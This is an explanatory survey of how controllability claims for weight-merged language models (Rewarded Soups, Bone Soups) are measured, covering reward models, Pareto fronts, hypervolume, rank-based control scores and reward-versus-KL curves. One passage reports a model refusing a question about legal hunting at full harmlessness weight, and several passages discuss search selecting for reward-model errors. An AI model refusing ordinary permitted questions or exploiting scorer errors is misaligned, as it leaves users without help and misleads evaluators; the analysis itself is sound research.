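# Evaluating controllability claims when the same reward models both steer and score

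## Steering by weight-space search, and what a controllability claim says

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. Some users want full and direct answers from a model, while others want it to stay well clear of anything risky. Research on controllability (many papers write "steerability") looks for ways to let someone state such a preference and have the model's behaviour change accordingly, preferably without retraining. One family of methods, called weight-space search, starts from several versions of a model, each tuned toward a different goal, tries many settings or mixtures of their weights, and keeps those that score best. The scores usually come from reward models, which give a response a number meant to predict how much people would prefer it.

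Researchers call the goals objectives, and the standard pair is helpfulness and harmlessness. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) explain in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that the two conflict because helpfulness rewards thorough, detailed answers while harmlessness rewards safety and politeness, and a thorough answer to a dangerous question is unsafe.

### Reward models

Reward models learn from comparisons because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual method. Annotators read a prompt and two responses, and pick the better one. After collecting many such choices, engineers take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small component that outputs a single number, r. They then adjust the weights until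 the responses people picked tend to get the higher numbers.

The link between numbers and choices is normally the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If both responses have the same score, the formula predicts an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

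The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every response's score would leave all the predictions unchanged. An average harmlessness score of 2.1 is therefore meaningful only when compared with another model's average on the same prompts.

Even the differences are estimates. The formula wrongly assumes that all annotators share one set of preferences, and the data are finite and cover only the kinds of responses that annotators saw. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish the learned reward from the true utility, which nobody observes, and treat the gap between them as an error that varies by response.

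Recent tests suggest that the gap is not small. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with people's choices between chatbot answers, leaving out ties. On 376 general prompts, a proprietary model matched the human choice 74.2% of the time and a public one 59.6%, where chance would give 50%. Both did better on mathematics (87.5% and 70.8%). Predicting what a particular user wants is harder than predicting what people generally prefer. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests predictions of individual preferences, the best model stayed below 76% in every domain.

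Even a reward model with 60% accuracy can rank two systems correctly when its scores are averaged over a thousand prompts, provided its errors are unrelated to how the systems differ. If it consistently overrates long answers and one system writes longer answers, averaging over more prompts will not remove that bias.

### Experts and weighted averages

To train a helpful expert, engineers sample the starting model's answers to prompts, score them with a helpfulness reward model, and use reinforcement learning to adjust the weights so that the model gives higher-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Engineers train a second expert the same way, using a harmlessness reward model.

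Changing every weight for every expert takes a lot of compute and memory, so researchers often train LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters instead. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and adds a trained correction, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction needs only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Each expert is then the shared starting model plus a small set of corrections.

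With the experts in hand, mixing them is arithmetic:

θ = λ₁ · θ(helpful) + λ₂ · θ(harmless)

Here θ is the full list of weights, and the λs are the merging coefficients, which set how much each expert contributes. In the simplest methods, the coefficients are non-negative and sum to one. A weight that equals 0.30 in the helpful expert and 0.10 in the harmless one becomes 0.25 under coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25. The result is one ordinary model that takes no more compute to run than either expert.

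Neural networks are not linear, so averaging the weights of two networks that each learned from scratch generally produces a network that performs poorly. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) made weight averaging popular for steering. Its method depends on all experts starting from the same pretrained model, so that their weights stay close together. Its working hypothesis is that, on every reward, the mixture scores at least as well as the same weighted average of the experts' scores. For example, if the helpful expert scores 2 on helpfulness and the harmless expert scores 0, an even mixture should score at least 1. The paper proves an approximate version for simple quadratic rewards and tests the hypothesis by experiment, but it gives no general proof.

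### Rewarded Soups

Rewarded Soups is the simplest case of steering by weights. It trains one expert per reward model. The user supplies a preference vector, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. The method can use these numbers as the coefficients for merging the experts. If the user's preferences change, the system averages the experts again without further training.

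The older alternative is to train a separate model for each preference vector on a sum of the rewards, weighted in the desired proportions. Lee and colleagues report that covering eleven preference vectors this way on a helpful-harmless task took 101.94 GPU hours, compared with 18.53 for Rewarded Soups.

The original language experiments used LLaMA-7B, a small open model of the time. For news summaries, one reward model assessed completeness and the other faithfulness to the article. As Rame and colleagues moved the coefficient from one expert to the other, the mixtures scored above the straight line joining the two experts, and close to models trained separately for each trade-off. With all the weight on the completeness expert, a summary of a story from Malawi mentions mobs, suspected vampires, the UN and the US embassy. With all the weight on the faithfulness expert, the summary is just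 "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death". The coefficient certainly controlled some property of the summaries, but a reader might describe that property as length.

The assistant experiment in *Rewarded Soups* used up to four reward models, all of which judged general answer quality. The version that trades helpfulness against harmlessness comes from later work that uses *Rewarded Soups* as its baseline. *MAPES* (2026) still cites *Rewarded Soups* as the standard example of a weight-space method, although papers on newer methods, including the one by Lee and colleagues, report better trade-offs in reward-model scores.

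One weakness matters for everything that follows. The user's preferences need not be the best merging coefficients. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show this with a model of just two weights, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²  
r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first expert sits at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). A user who cares equally about both rewards gets the midpoint, (2, 0), where the average reward is −3.5. The average is highest at (2, −0.6), where it is −2.6. This point is closer to the second expert in y because the second reward falls off more steeply in that direction than the first.

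Their remedy is to train each expert on a blend of the rewards, mostly its own objective with some of the other, and then solve for the coefficients. With a 70/30 blend, a user who wants 60% helpfulness and 40% harmlessness gets coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25. Other methods search instead of using a formula. Model Swarms, for example, moves a population of fine-tuned models through weight space toward higher scores.

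### Where the reward models enter

Once a method selects among candidate weights, the same reward models can do three jobs:

```
1. TRAIN   starting model  --> helpfulness scores   --> helpful expert
           starting model  --> harmlessness scores  --> harmless expert

2. CHOOSE  many candidate mixtures or settings
                           --> the same two scores  --> the one to keep

3. REPORT  the kept model, on test prompts
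                           --> the same two scores  --> the published result
```

Rewarded Soups has all three steps, at least in its general form. In the second step, Rame and colleagues sample many sets of coefficients and keep the set that maximises the user's reward on validation prompts. When the preference vector is known, they can skip this search and use the vector directly as the coefficients, so they need the reward models only for training and reporting.

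Bone Soups involves more selection. Xie and colleagues try three ways of blending the rewards used to train the experts, train with each for a fifth of the full run, and keep the blend whose reward scores give the best hypervolume (a single number that summarises a set of trade-offs). They then try five strengths of an adjustment that moves the merged model further from its starting point, and keep the one that does best on validation data. On the assistant task, the helpfulness and harmlessness reward models used to train the experts also produce the final scores.

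The third step uses new prompts, which guards against a model that has merely adapted to particular questions. But it uses the same scorer as before, and a search that keeps whatever scores highest may select for the scorer's errors as well as real improvements.

### Three claims under one word

A paper that reports "strong controllability" on such evidence may be claiming any of these:

- **(a)** The method raises the given scores.
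- **(b)** Changing the preference vector moves the scores in the right direction.
- **(c)** Users get more of what the objective's name promises, such as helpfulness.

Claims (a) and (b) are about the reward models' scores. To test (a), researchers compare the steered model's average reward with that of the starting model or a rival method, on prompts not used in training or selection. To test (b), they sweep the preference vector, say from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and check whether the helpfulness score rises with the weight on helpfulness. Both tests can use the search scorer, which is the reward model used to select the model weights. This isn't circular, because the claims are only about the scores it gives.

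A method can score better than another and still be less controllable. On a summarisation task, Xie and colleagues found that a rival method, which steers by writing target scores into the prompt, achieved a better overall set of scores than their own method but followed the stated preferences less reliably. A method could also follow every change in the preference vector while scoring below the unmodified starting model throughout.

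Claim (c) is about people, or about behaviour that someone can describe without mentioning a reward model. Lee and colleagues, whose method puts the preference into the prompt instead of the model's weights, give the example of the question "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, elk and so on. At an even split, it added advice about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replied "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question." The preference vector plainly changed the behaviour, and most people would say it made the answers to this prompt more cautious. But the refusal may not have prevented any harm, since deer hunting is legal in many places and the even-split answer already covered the law.

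How well a score can stand in for (c) depends on how the annotators produced the comparisons. Much work on this pair relies on Anthropic's 2022 Helpful and Harmless dataset, including Bone Soups and the experiments by Lee and colleagues. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the dataset. For the helpful part, crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply, considering quality, comprehensiveness and accuracy. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful replies from the model and then marked the more harmful of two. They had no definition of harm and no instruction to weigh anything else.

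The auditors read about 4,200 of the replies that had been chosen as the less harmful. Only 11.8% were refusals or explanations of the problem, which is what one would hope for. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had produced nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had been chosen because the alternative was worse.

A reward model learns only differences between responses, and "less bad than the other one" is a legitimate difference to learn. The crowdworkers may well have ordered every pair correctly, but a reward model that fits such comparisons faithfully can still give gibberish a good harmlessness score. A method that raised the score by producing more gibberish would not help users, yet it would satisfy (a), and also (b) if the gibberish increased with the weight on harmlessness.

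Rame and colleagues distinguish the proxy reward used in training from the user's actual reward. They prove that some mixture will be optimal for the user if the mixtures cover the best available trade-offs and the user's actual reward is a weighted sum of the proxies. This result addresses uncertainty about how much a user cares about harmlessness, but not whether the harmlessness model measures harmlessness. In their image-captioning tests, mixing also helped on some metrics that were not used as training rewards, but those metrics were automatic too.

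Supporting (c) requires other evidence, such as people's comparisons of outputs at different settings, or counts of how often the model gives dangerous instructions and how often it refuses ordinary questions. Xie and colleagues present their method as a way of "addressing diverse user needs". They add GPT-4 as a second judge on one question-answering trade-off and list the absence of human evaluation among their limitations. Their results on the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness bear on (a) and (b).

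## What Pareto plots, hypervolume and controllability scores measure

Comparing two averages is enough to check whether a method raises the score on a single objective. When there are two objectives, a method may gain on helpfulness but lose on harmlessness, so researchers use Pareto dominance to decide whether one outcome beats another.

### Dominance and the plotted front

One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. For two lists of average scores, v and u:

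v dominates u if vᵢ ≥ uᵢ for every objective i, and vⱼ > uⱼ for at least one objective j

A model that averages 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness dominates one that averages 0.5 on both. If the second model instead averages 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.7 on harmlessness, neither dominates, and which is better depends on the user. The Pareto front is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates. Researchers can't measure every outcome a language model could achieve, so a published front approximates the true one with the undominated outcomes among those they measured.

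To make a Pareto plot, researchers sweep the preference vector. In the Bone Soups experiments, Xie and colleagues use eleven vectors for two objectives, spaced 0.1 apart. With three objectives, the same spacing needs 66. For each vector in the two-objective case, they build the merged model, generate answers to the test prompts and average each reward model's scores. The two averages give one point on a chart with one objective on each axis. They join the points in order of preference weight, so the line doubles back if a method responds in the wrong order. If a chart's points are neither joined nor labelled, readers can't tell which preference produced which point.

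A Pareto plot shows well where a method fails. Lee and colleagues varied how they drew the preference vectors for training. When most draws fell near an even split, their model produced a good front for harmlessness against helpfulness, but its front for humour against helpfulness collapsed. Drawing more vectors near the two ends restored it. A single summary number would also have dropped, but it would not have shown which users were served worse.

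Some gaps in a front come from using the preference vector as weights in a sum. Suppose a model can reach (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4). None of these points dominates another. For any weights that sum to 1, the better of the two extreme points has a weighted sum of at least 0.5, while the middle point always has 0.4. A method that maximises the weighted sum will therefore never return the middle point, even to a user who finds a zero on either objective unacceptable. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the convex coverage set as the outcomes that some weighting would select. This set can be smaller than the Pareto front.

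Dominance can also be used to compare whole fronts. Method A clearly beats method B if, for every point of B, A has a point that matches or dominates it, and the reverse is not true. Few comparisons have a clear winner by this test, because most pairs of fronts cross somewhere. In *Dominance Move*, Li and Yao (2017) give this as one reason people want numerical scores. The other is that people want to know how large a difference is.

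### Hypervolume

The most common number is the hypervolume. Pick a reference point r that is worse than every outcome of interest. Each point v on the front then defines a box with r at one corner and v at the opposite one, and the box contains every outcome that v matches or beats, down to r. Hypervolume is the total volume that the boxes cover:

HV(F; r) = volume of the union, over all points v in F, of the boxes [r, v]

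With two objectives this is an area. Take three points, (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2), with the reference point at (0, 0). The boxes overlap, and overlaps count once, so it is easiest to cut the covered region into vertical strips:

```
first score 0.0 to 0.2:   width 0.2 x height 0.8 = 0.16
first score 0.2 to 0.5:   width 0.3 x height 0.5 = 0.15
first score 0.5 to 0.8:   width 0.3 x height 0.2 = 0.06

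total = 0.37
```

A fourth point at (0.4, 0.4) would add nothing, since the box for (0.5, 0.5) already covers it. Removing (0.5, 0.5) would cut the total to 0.28.

Hypervolume is popular because a front that is better than another in the sense of dominance has a higher hypervolume, as long as the reference point is suitable. The survey *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) describes this property, called strict monotonicity, as still unique to measures based on hypervolume. Calculation time is a drawback only with many objectives. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) cites a proof that exact calculation can't stay fast as the number of objectives grows, unless P = NP, but it takes very little time with the two or three objectives usual in language-model papers.

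One front can have a higher hypervolume than another without dominating it, though people often read the number as if it showed dominance. The point (0.6, 0.6) has a hypervolume of 0.36, while the pair (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) has 0.28, yet a user who cares about only one objective would prefer the pair.

Hypervolume also favours balanced outcomes, as de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. With the reference point at (0, 0), the point (0.5, 0.5) covers an area of 0.25 and (0.9, 0.1) covers 0.09, although both pairs of scores sum to one.

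Most importantly for controllability, the hypervolume formula doesn't include the preference vectors. Suppose the three points in the worked example came from the vectors (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), in that order. If the first and last models were swapped, a user who asked only for harmlessness would get the most helpful model and a user who asked only for helpfulness would get the most harmless one, but the hypervolume would still be 0.37.

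### The reference point

*Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026) describes the choice of reference point as crucial and requires one that every point on the true front dominates. Infinitely many points meet that condition, and choosing a different one can change which method has the largest hypervolume.

Li and Yao give an example in which moving the reference point reverses the hypervolume ranking of two unchanged solution sets, P and Q. Lower values are better in this problem, so the reference point lies above the solutions. With the reference point at (11, 9), P has a hypervolume of 44 and Q has 40. At (10, 11), P has 48 and Q has 49.

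The same reversal can occur with scores where higher is better. With the reference point at (0, 0), the single point (0.6, 0.6) beats the pair (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) by 0.36 to 0.28, as above. With the reference point at (−1, −1), the single point covers 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, while the pair covers 2.88. A nearby reference point gives more credit for balance. As the reference point moves away, the boxes become long strips, and the best score that a method reaches on each objective separately matters most. The pair reaches 0.8 on both objectives, while the single point reaches only 0.6.

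In an engineering problem, zero may mean that no fuel was burned or no money was spent. Reward-model scores have no natural zero, because only the differences between them matter. Choosing a hypervolume reference point for these scores therefore means deciding how much weight to give extreme settings relative to balanced ones, though papers seldom present the choice that way.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues follow a common convention of rescaling the scores so that the worst and best results among the compared methods become 0 and 1, then putting the reference point slightly below the worst corner. This removes differences of scale between objectives but makes each method's hypervolume depend on which other methods are compared. Adding a very poor method can move the reference point far enough away to swap the order of two good ones. For the same reason, hypervolumes from two papers,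 such as 1.24 and 0.9, can't be compared unless the papers use the same scorers, scaling and reference point.

### Spread and the best available option

Several papers supplement hypervolume with sparsity, the average squared distance between neighbouring points on the front. For a front of N points and K objectives, Park and Sung sort the scores on each objective and compute:

SP = (1 / (N − 1)) × the sum, over the K objectives, of the squared gaps between neighbouring scores

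In the worked example, neighbouring points differ by 0.3 on each objective, so the sparsity is 0.18. Lower sparsity is meant to be better, because closely and evenly spaced points give users finer choices. But a model whose behaviour never changes puts all its points in the same place and gets a sparsity of zero, the best possible value. On helpfulness against harmlessness, Xie and colleagues report a sparsity of 0.33 for their own method, the worst of the four they compared, and 0.07 for Rewards-in-Context, which writes target scores into the prompt. But their method had the highest hypervolume (1.24) and Rewards-in-Context had the lowest (0.45). They observe that a better front usually covers a wider range and so has larger gaps, and they use sparsity only to distinguish between methods that are close on other measures.

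Expected utility brings the user's preferences in, although not in the way one would hope. It asks how well off users would be if each could pick the best point on the front for their own weights:

EU = average, over preference vectors w, of the largest value of w · v among the points v on the front

Here w · v is the weighted sum of the scores. If all weightings are equally common, the worked example has an expected utility of 0.65. Users who put less than half their weight on the first objective pick (0.2, 0.8), and the rest pick (0.8, 0.2). Since no user picks (0.5, 0.5), removing it lowers the hypervolume but doesn't change the expected utility.

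A user of a steered model states a preference and receives whatever the model produces for it, whereas the formula assumes that the user picks the best point on the front. Suppose the controls work backwards, so that everyone who leans toward one objective gets the point that favours the other. These users receive 0.35 on average, but the formula still returns 0.65 because the better points are still on the front. De las Heras Molins and colleagues object more generally that the measure assumes a perfectly rational choice among the outcomes, which a model that responds to a stated preference cannot guarantee.

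The inner product, which Xie and colleagues also report, fixes this problem. It multiplies each preference vector by the scores of the model that the vector produced, so the backwards controls would get 0.35. However, it combines quality with responsiveness. A model that scores 0.7 on both objectives regardless of the request has an inner product of 0.7 for every user. That is higher than the 0.65 that users in the worked example get when the system gives each of them the best of its three points.

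### Whether the scores follow the preference

Some reinforcement learning papers instead report the cosine of the angle between the preference vector and the score vector, which is 1 when both point the same way.

Cosine similarity doesn't show which objective received too much, because the angle it measures has no sign. For a user who wants an even split, the outcomes (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) both have a similarity of 0.86. A model can also do fairly well while ignoring the user's preference. If it always has equal positive scores on two objectives, its similarity can't fall below 0.71 for any preference. The measure also depends on the scorer's zero point, which is arbitrary for a reward model. If a preference of (0.8, 0.2) produces scores of (0.8, 0.2), the similarity is 1, but adding one point to both scores lowers it to 0.94.

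Researchers also disagree about what a preference vector means. Weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness could be an exchange rate, where one point of helpfulness is worth four points of harmlessness, or a target, where the user wants the two scores in a ratio of four to one. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) adopt the target reading. They define controllability as systematic variation in behaviour that is consistent with the stated preferences, and train a language model with a penalty whenever its average reward vector is too far from the preference vector.

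He and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small game in which a fisherman can either fish or gather wood. When they trained agents on a weighted sum of the two rewards, one activity dominated the outcomes across nine different weightings, which they count as a failure to follow preferences. The new method produced outcomes close to the stated proportions. But if the weights are read as exchange rates rather than target proportions, and an hour of fishing always yields the same catch, someone who values fish slightly more than wood should spend every hour fishing. Cosine similarity treats the weights as targets, while expected utility and the inner product treat them as exchange rates, so the scores can disagree about the same model even when each is calculated correctly.

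The controllability score in Bone Soups avoids this dispute by looking only at order. Xie and colleagues take every pair of preference vectors and check whether the one with the larger weight on an objective also produced the higher score on it. The pair counts only if the order matches on every objective. For N preference vectors:

C = (number of ordered pairs that match on every objective) / (N(N − 1))

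The worked example has a controllability score of 1, and swapping its first and last models reduces it to 0. Eleven vectors give 55 distinct pairs, so each mismatch lowers the score by about 0.018. On the summarisation task from the previous section, Rewards-in-Context had a higher hypervolume than Bone Soups (1.23 against 1.12) but a lower controllability score (0.82 against 1.00), because 10 of its 55 pairs were out of order. Only six of its eleven points were on its own front. For each of the other five preferences, another of its settings was at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one.

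Models can also be out of order when all of them are on the Pareto front. For helpfulness against harmlessness, all eleven Rewarded Soups models were on the front, but the method's controllability score was 0.84, which corresponds to nine mismatched pairs. Because no model on the front dominates another, one model in each pair is higher on helpfulness and the other is higher on harmlessness. A mismatch therefore means that both scores moved the wrong way.

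Xie and colleagues call controllability the most important aspect of the task, but they use hypervolume to choose how strongly to blend the rewards because they assume it represents the front's overall performance. For the question-answering trade-off between factuality and completeness, this selected the blend with the lowest controllability score of the three they tried. It scored 0.93 after full training, while the other two scored 0.96 and 0.98. These scores correspond to 51, 53 and 54 pairs out of 55, so the differences are small and may be noise.

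The controllability score's biggest limitation is that it ignores the size of changes. A model gets a perfect 1 if its helpfulness score rises steadily from 0.499 to 0.501 across the whole sweep while its harmlessness score falls just as slightly, though no user would notice any change. A model that doesn't respond to steering also wouldn't normally score zero. If its measured helpfulness and harmlessness vary only through independent random noise, about a quarter of the pairs will match by chance, and if the noise always raises one as it lowers the other, about half will.

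With three objectives, the formula as written also has a problem with ties, where two different vectors give an objective the same weight. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) tie on the first objective, so the pair matches only if the two models' scores on that objective are exactly equal, which almost never happens with measured averages. On a grid of 66 vectors, 660 of the 2,145 pairs have such a tie, so even a perfectly steered model would score about 0.69. Xie and colleagues tabulate scores only for two objectives, where the problem doesn't arise.

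De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose a different measure of order, Spearman's rank correlation, calculated separately for each objective. List the weights that the preference vectors put on an objective, list the scores that resulted, replace both lists by ranks, and compute the ordinary correlation between the ranks. Without ties, for n preference vectors:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

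Suppose weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 produce scores that rank 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5. Two ranks are off by one, so the squared differences sum to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. ρ is 1 if the score always rises with the weight, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if the ranks are uncorrelated.

Each objective has its own correlation, so the reader can see which controls work. Like the Bone Soups score, though, ranks don't capture the size of the change or the quality of the results. A terrible model with perfectly ordered scores has a correlation of 1. The measure also assumes that each score should rise steadily with its own weight. That is reasonable for two objectives, but with three or more, a score can legitimately fall a little when its weight rises if the weight on a related objective falls at the same time.

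### Agents that cannot respond to a preference

These blind spots could be rare in practice. De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested this with agents trained to play three games. They compared an agent that receives a preference vector with two that cannot respond to one. A usable measure of controllability should at least distinguish the first agent from the other two.

Each game has three rewards. Tetris rewards clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating pieces. Snake, in which many snakes compete on one grid, rewards eating food and eating the remains of other snakes, and penalizes collisions. The third game is a simplified multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It rewards gaining experience and destroying towers, and penalizes dying.

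All the agents use versions of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The conditioned agent receives the weights as part of its input. An unconditioned agent trains on the same randomly drawn weights but never sees them, so it learns one compromise. The third agent is ordinary PPO, which adds the rewards into one number. For every algorithm and game, the researchers trained 30 agents from different random seeds and picked the best runs by game performance and total reward, so the results describe selected agents rather than the average of the 30. They then ran 30 batches of games, giving the conditioned agent a different weight vector for each batch, with the vectors evenly spaced.

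| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Cosine similarity | Spearman, by objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | Ordinary PPO | 1.330 | 2.307 | 0.788 | none |
| MOBA | Unconditioned | 0.345 | 1.648 | 0.764 | none |
| MOBA | Conditioned | 0.365 | 1.690 | 0.848 | deaths 0.520, experience 0.737, towers 0.056 |
| Snake | Ordinary PPO | 1.168 | 1.990 | 0.783 | none |
| Snake | Unconditioned | 0.310 | 1.762 | 0.760 | none |
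| Snake | Conditioned | 1.021 | 1.971 | 0.783 | food −0.160, remains −0.655, collisions 0.959 |
| Tetris | Ordinary PPO | 0.127 | 5.680 | 0.651 | none |
| Tetris | Unconditioned | 0.118 | 5.706 | 0.646 | none |
| Tetris | Conditioned | 0.428 | 5.817 | 0.716 | lines 0.874, drops 0.733, rotation 0.695 |

Ordinary PPO, which nobody can steer, had the highest hypervolume in MOBA and Snake, and its lead in MOBA was very large. With rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1 and the reference point 0.1 below the worst corner, the largest possible hypervolume for three objectives is 1.1³, or 1.331. PPO reached 1.330 in MOBA with one fixed way of playing. It evidently did about as well on all three rewards as any agent in the comparison, and a single outcome that good is enough to produce nearly the maximum hypervolume.

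Ordinary PPO also had the best expected utility in those two games. The conditioned agent scored best on cosine similarity in MOBA and Tetris, but the margins seem too small to reflect the difference between some control and none, and in Snake it was level with ordinary PPO. Sparsity separated the conditioned agent from the other two in every game, but the conditioned agent had the worst value. In Tetris its sparsity was 0.0234, against 0.0001 or less for the others.

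The hypervolume result for MOBA is a valid measure of quality. If an agent is best on every objective, it serves all users better than a weaker agent that follows their preferences. But a larger hypervolume is not evidence of control, and a paper that calls its method "more controllable" on that basis is mistaken.

The Spearman values are the only ones in the table that show which controls work. In Tetris all three controls respond, and the one for clearing lines responds most strongly. In Snake, the correlation is 0.959 for avoiding collisions but −0.655 for eating remains, so increasing the weight on remains made the snake eat fewer of them. The researchers suspect a flaw in the reward design. Eating remains adds 0.01 to the reward, eating food adds 0.1 and a collision subtracts 1. Since the weights sum to one, more weight on remains leaves less for staying alive. Averaging the three Snake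 correlations would give 0.05, which would hide that one control works very well and another works in reverse.

They also changed the preference midway through a Tetris game, from equal weight on lines and drops to full weight on rotation. After a short lag, the agent rotated its pieces much more often. Anyone watching could confirm this without a score, and people should be able to check claims about behaviour this way.

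The experiment uses game-playing agents, so it can't show how often the same confusion affects papers on steering language models. The summarisation result in Bone Soups shows that the confusion can occur in that work too. A better reason for caution in applying the experiment's results to language models is that the games have exact scores.

### What all the measures take as given

Every measure in this section is calculated from a table of average scores. In Snake, the game's rules determine whether the snake has eaten. *From Parameter to Representation* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) merges image classifiers according to user preferences and reports hypervolume along with a separate measure of how well the results match the preference. Its scores are similarly direct, because they are accuracies on labelled images and a correct label is close to what the user wants.

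For a language model, the table contains a reward model's estimates. Xie and colleagues report that the two reward models behind their helpfulness and harmlessness results agree with annotators' choices on 72.6% and 73.7% of test comparisons. Their follow-up, *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), defines the quantity to maximise for a given preference as the weighted sum of the reward functions used to train the models. Under that definition, a higher reward counts as a better result even when the reward model is wrong.

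The table also has columns only for the chosen objectives, so it doesn't show whether steering made the answers worse in other ways. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini rated steered answers from 0 to 4 on the target concept, on following the user's instruction and on fluency. For broad sentiment targets, such as greater enthusiasm, a method that edits the internal activations of Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, scored 3.27 on the target concept, while prompting with three examples scored 2.97. On the harmonic mean of all three ratings, which penalises any low rating, prompting led by 3.35 to 3.21. A Pareto plot of two kinds of sentiment would have shown only the activation method's lead. The ratings come from another model, so they may have errors of their own.

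The worked example shows how scoring errors affect these metrics. Suppose the first reward model overrates a method's answers by 0.1 at every setting, perhaps because of a bias toward length. The three points become (0.3, 0.8), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.2). The strips have areas of 0.24, 0.15 and 0.06, so the hypervolume rises from 0.37 to 0.45, about 22%. Expected utility rises from 0.65 to 0.70. Both increase even though no answer has improved. The controllability score and both Spearman correlations stay at 1, and sparsity remains 0.18.

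A reward-model error does more damage when it raises one method's scores more than another's than when it raises them all equally. An equal error would leave the comparison intact if the reference point moved with the scores. None of these measures can detect an unequal error, because they are computed only from the scores. Detecting it takes other information, such as how far the model has moved from its starting point, which reward-versus-KL curves plot, or the scores that a held-out judge gives to the same front.

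Scoring errors can make a model appear more controllable than it is, as well as better than it is. For example, a model's real helpfulness and harmlessness might both be 0.5 at all three settings. As the weight on helpfulness rises, its answers grow longer but no more useful and no less safe. The helpfulness scorer underrates the short answers by 0.3 and overrates the long ones by 0.3, and the harmlessness scorer does the opposite. The measured points are then (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2), the same as in the worked example, with a hypervolume of 0.37 and a controllability score of 1. The real outcome is (0.5, 0.5) at every setting, with a hypervolume of 0.25, and the user controls only the length of the answers.

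## What reward-versus-KL curves show

A reward-versus-KL curve shows how much reward a steered model earns and how far it moved from its starting point, while a score shows only the reward. The distance matters because a reward model learns from a limited range of responses, and its scores become less reliable as the steered model's responses move outside that range.

### KL divergence

The starting point is usually a model that has learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how much the steered model's probabilities differ from the original's. If π is the steered model and π₀ the original:

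KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the original model gives each half the time. If the steered model gives the first answer 90% of the time, the KL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Two identical models have a KL of zero, and KL has no upper limit.

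A language model can write too many possible responses to list, so researchers estimate the KL from samples. They generate responses with the steered model, calculate each model's log probability for every token (a word or piece of a word), and add up the differences over each response. They then average these totals over many responses and prompts. *LIRE* (2024), for example, reports the mean over whole responses to the test prompts of a helpful-harmless dataset. Because the differences add up over tokens, longer responses tend to have a higher KL even if the model has changed no more per token.

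KL also appears in training. The penalty that keeps an expert close to its starting point is usually β × KL, subtracted from the reward, where β sets the penalty's strength.

To draw a curve, researchers need models at different distances from the original model. They can save checkpoints during a training run or train several models with different values of β, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) does. *LIRE* instead varies the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Each model gives a point, with KL on the horizontal axis and average reward on the vertical. The top left is best because reward is high and the model has changed little. The undominated points form a KL-reward front.

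Many papers use the square root of KL for the horizontal axis. In the two-answer example, moving the first answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a KL of 0.020, and moving it from 0.5 to 0.7 gives 0.082. Doubling the shift roughly quadruples the KL. If the first answer is worth one point more than the second, the two shifts raise the average reward by 0.1 and 0.2, so the plot of average reward against the square root of KL is close to a straight line.

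### The gold-and-proxy experiment

Plotting a curve of real quality would require many human judgements at every point, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

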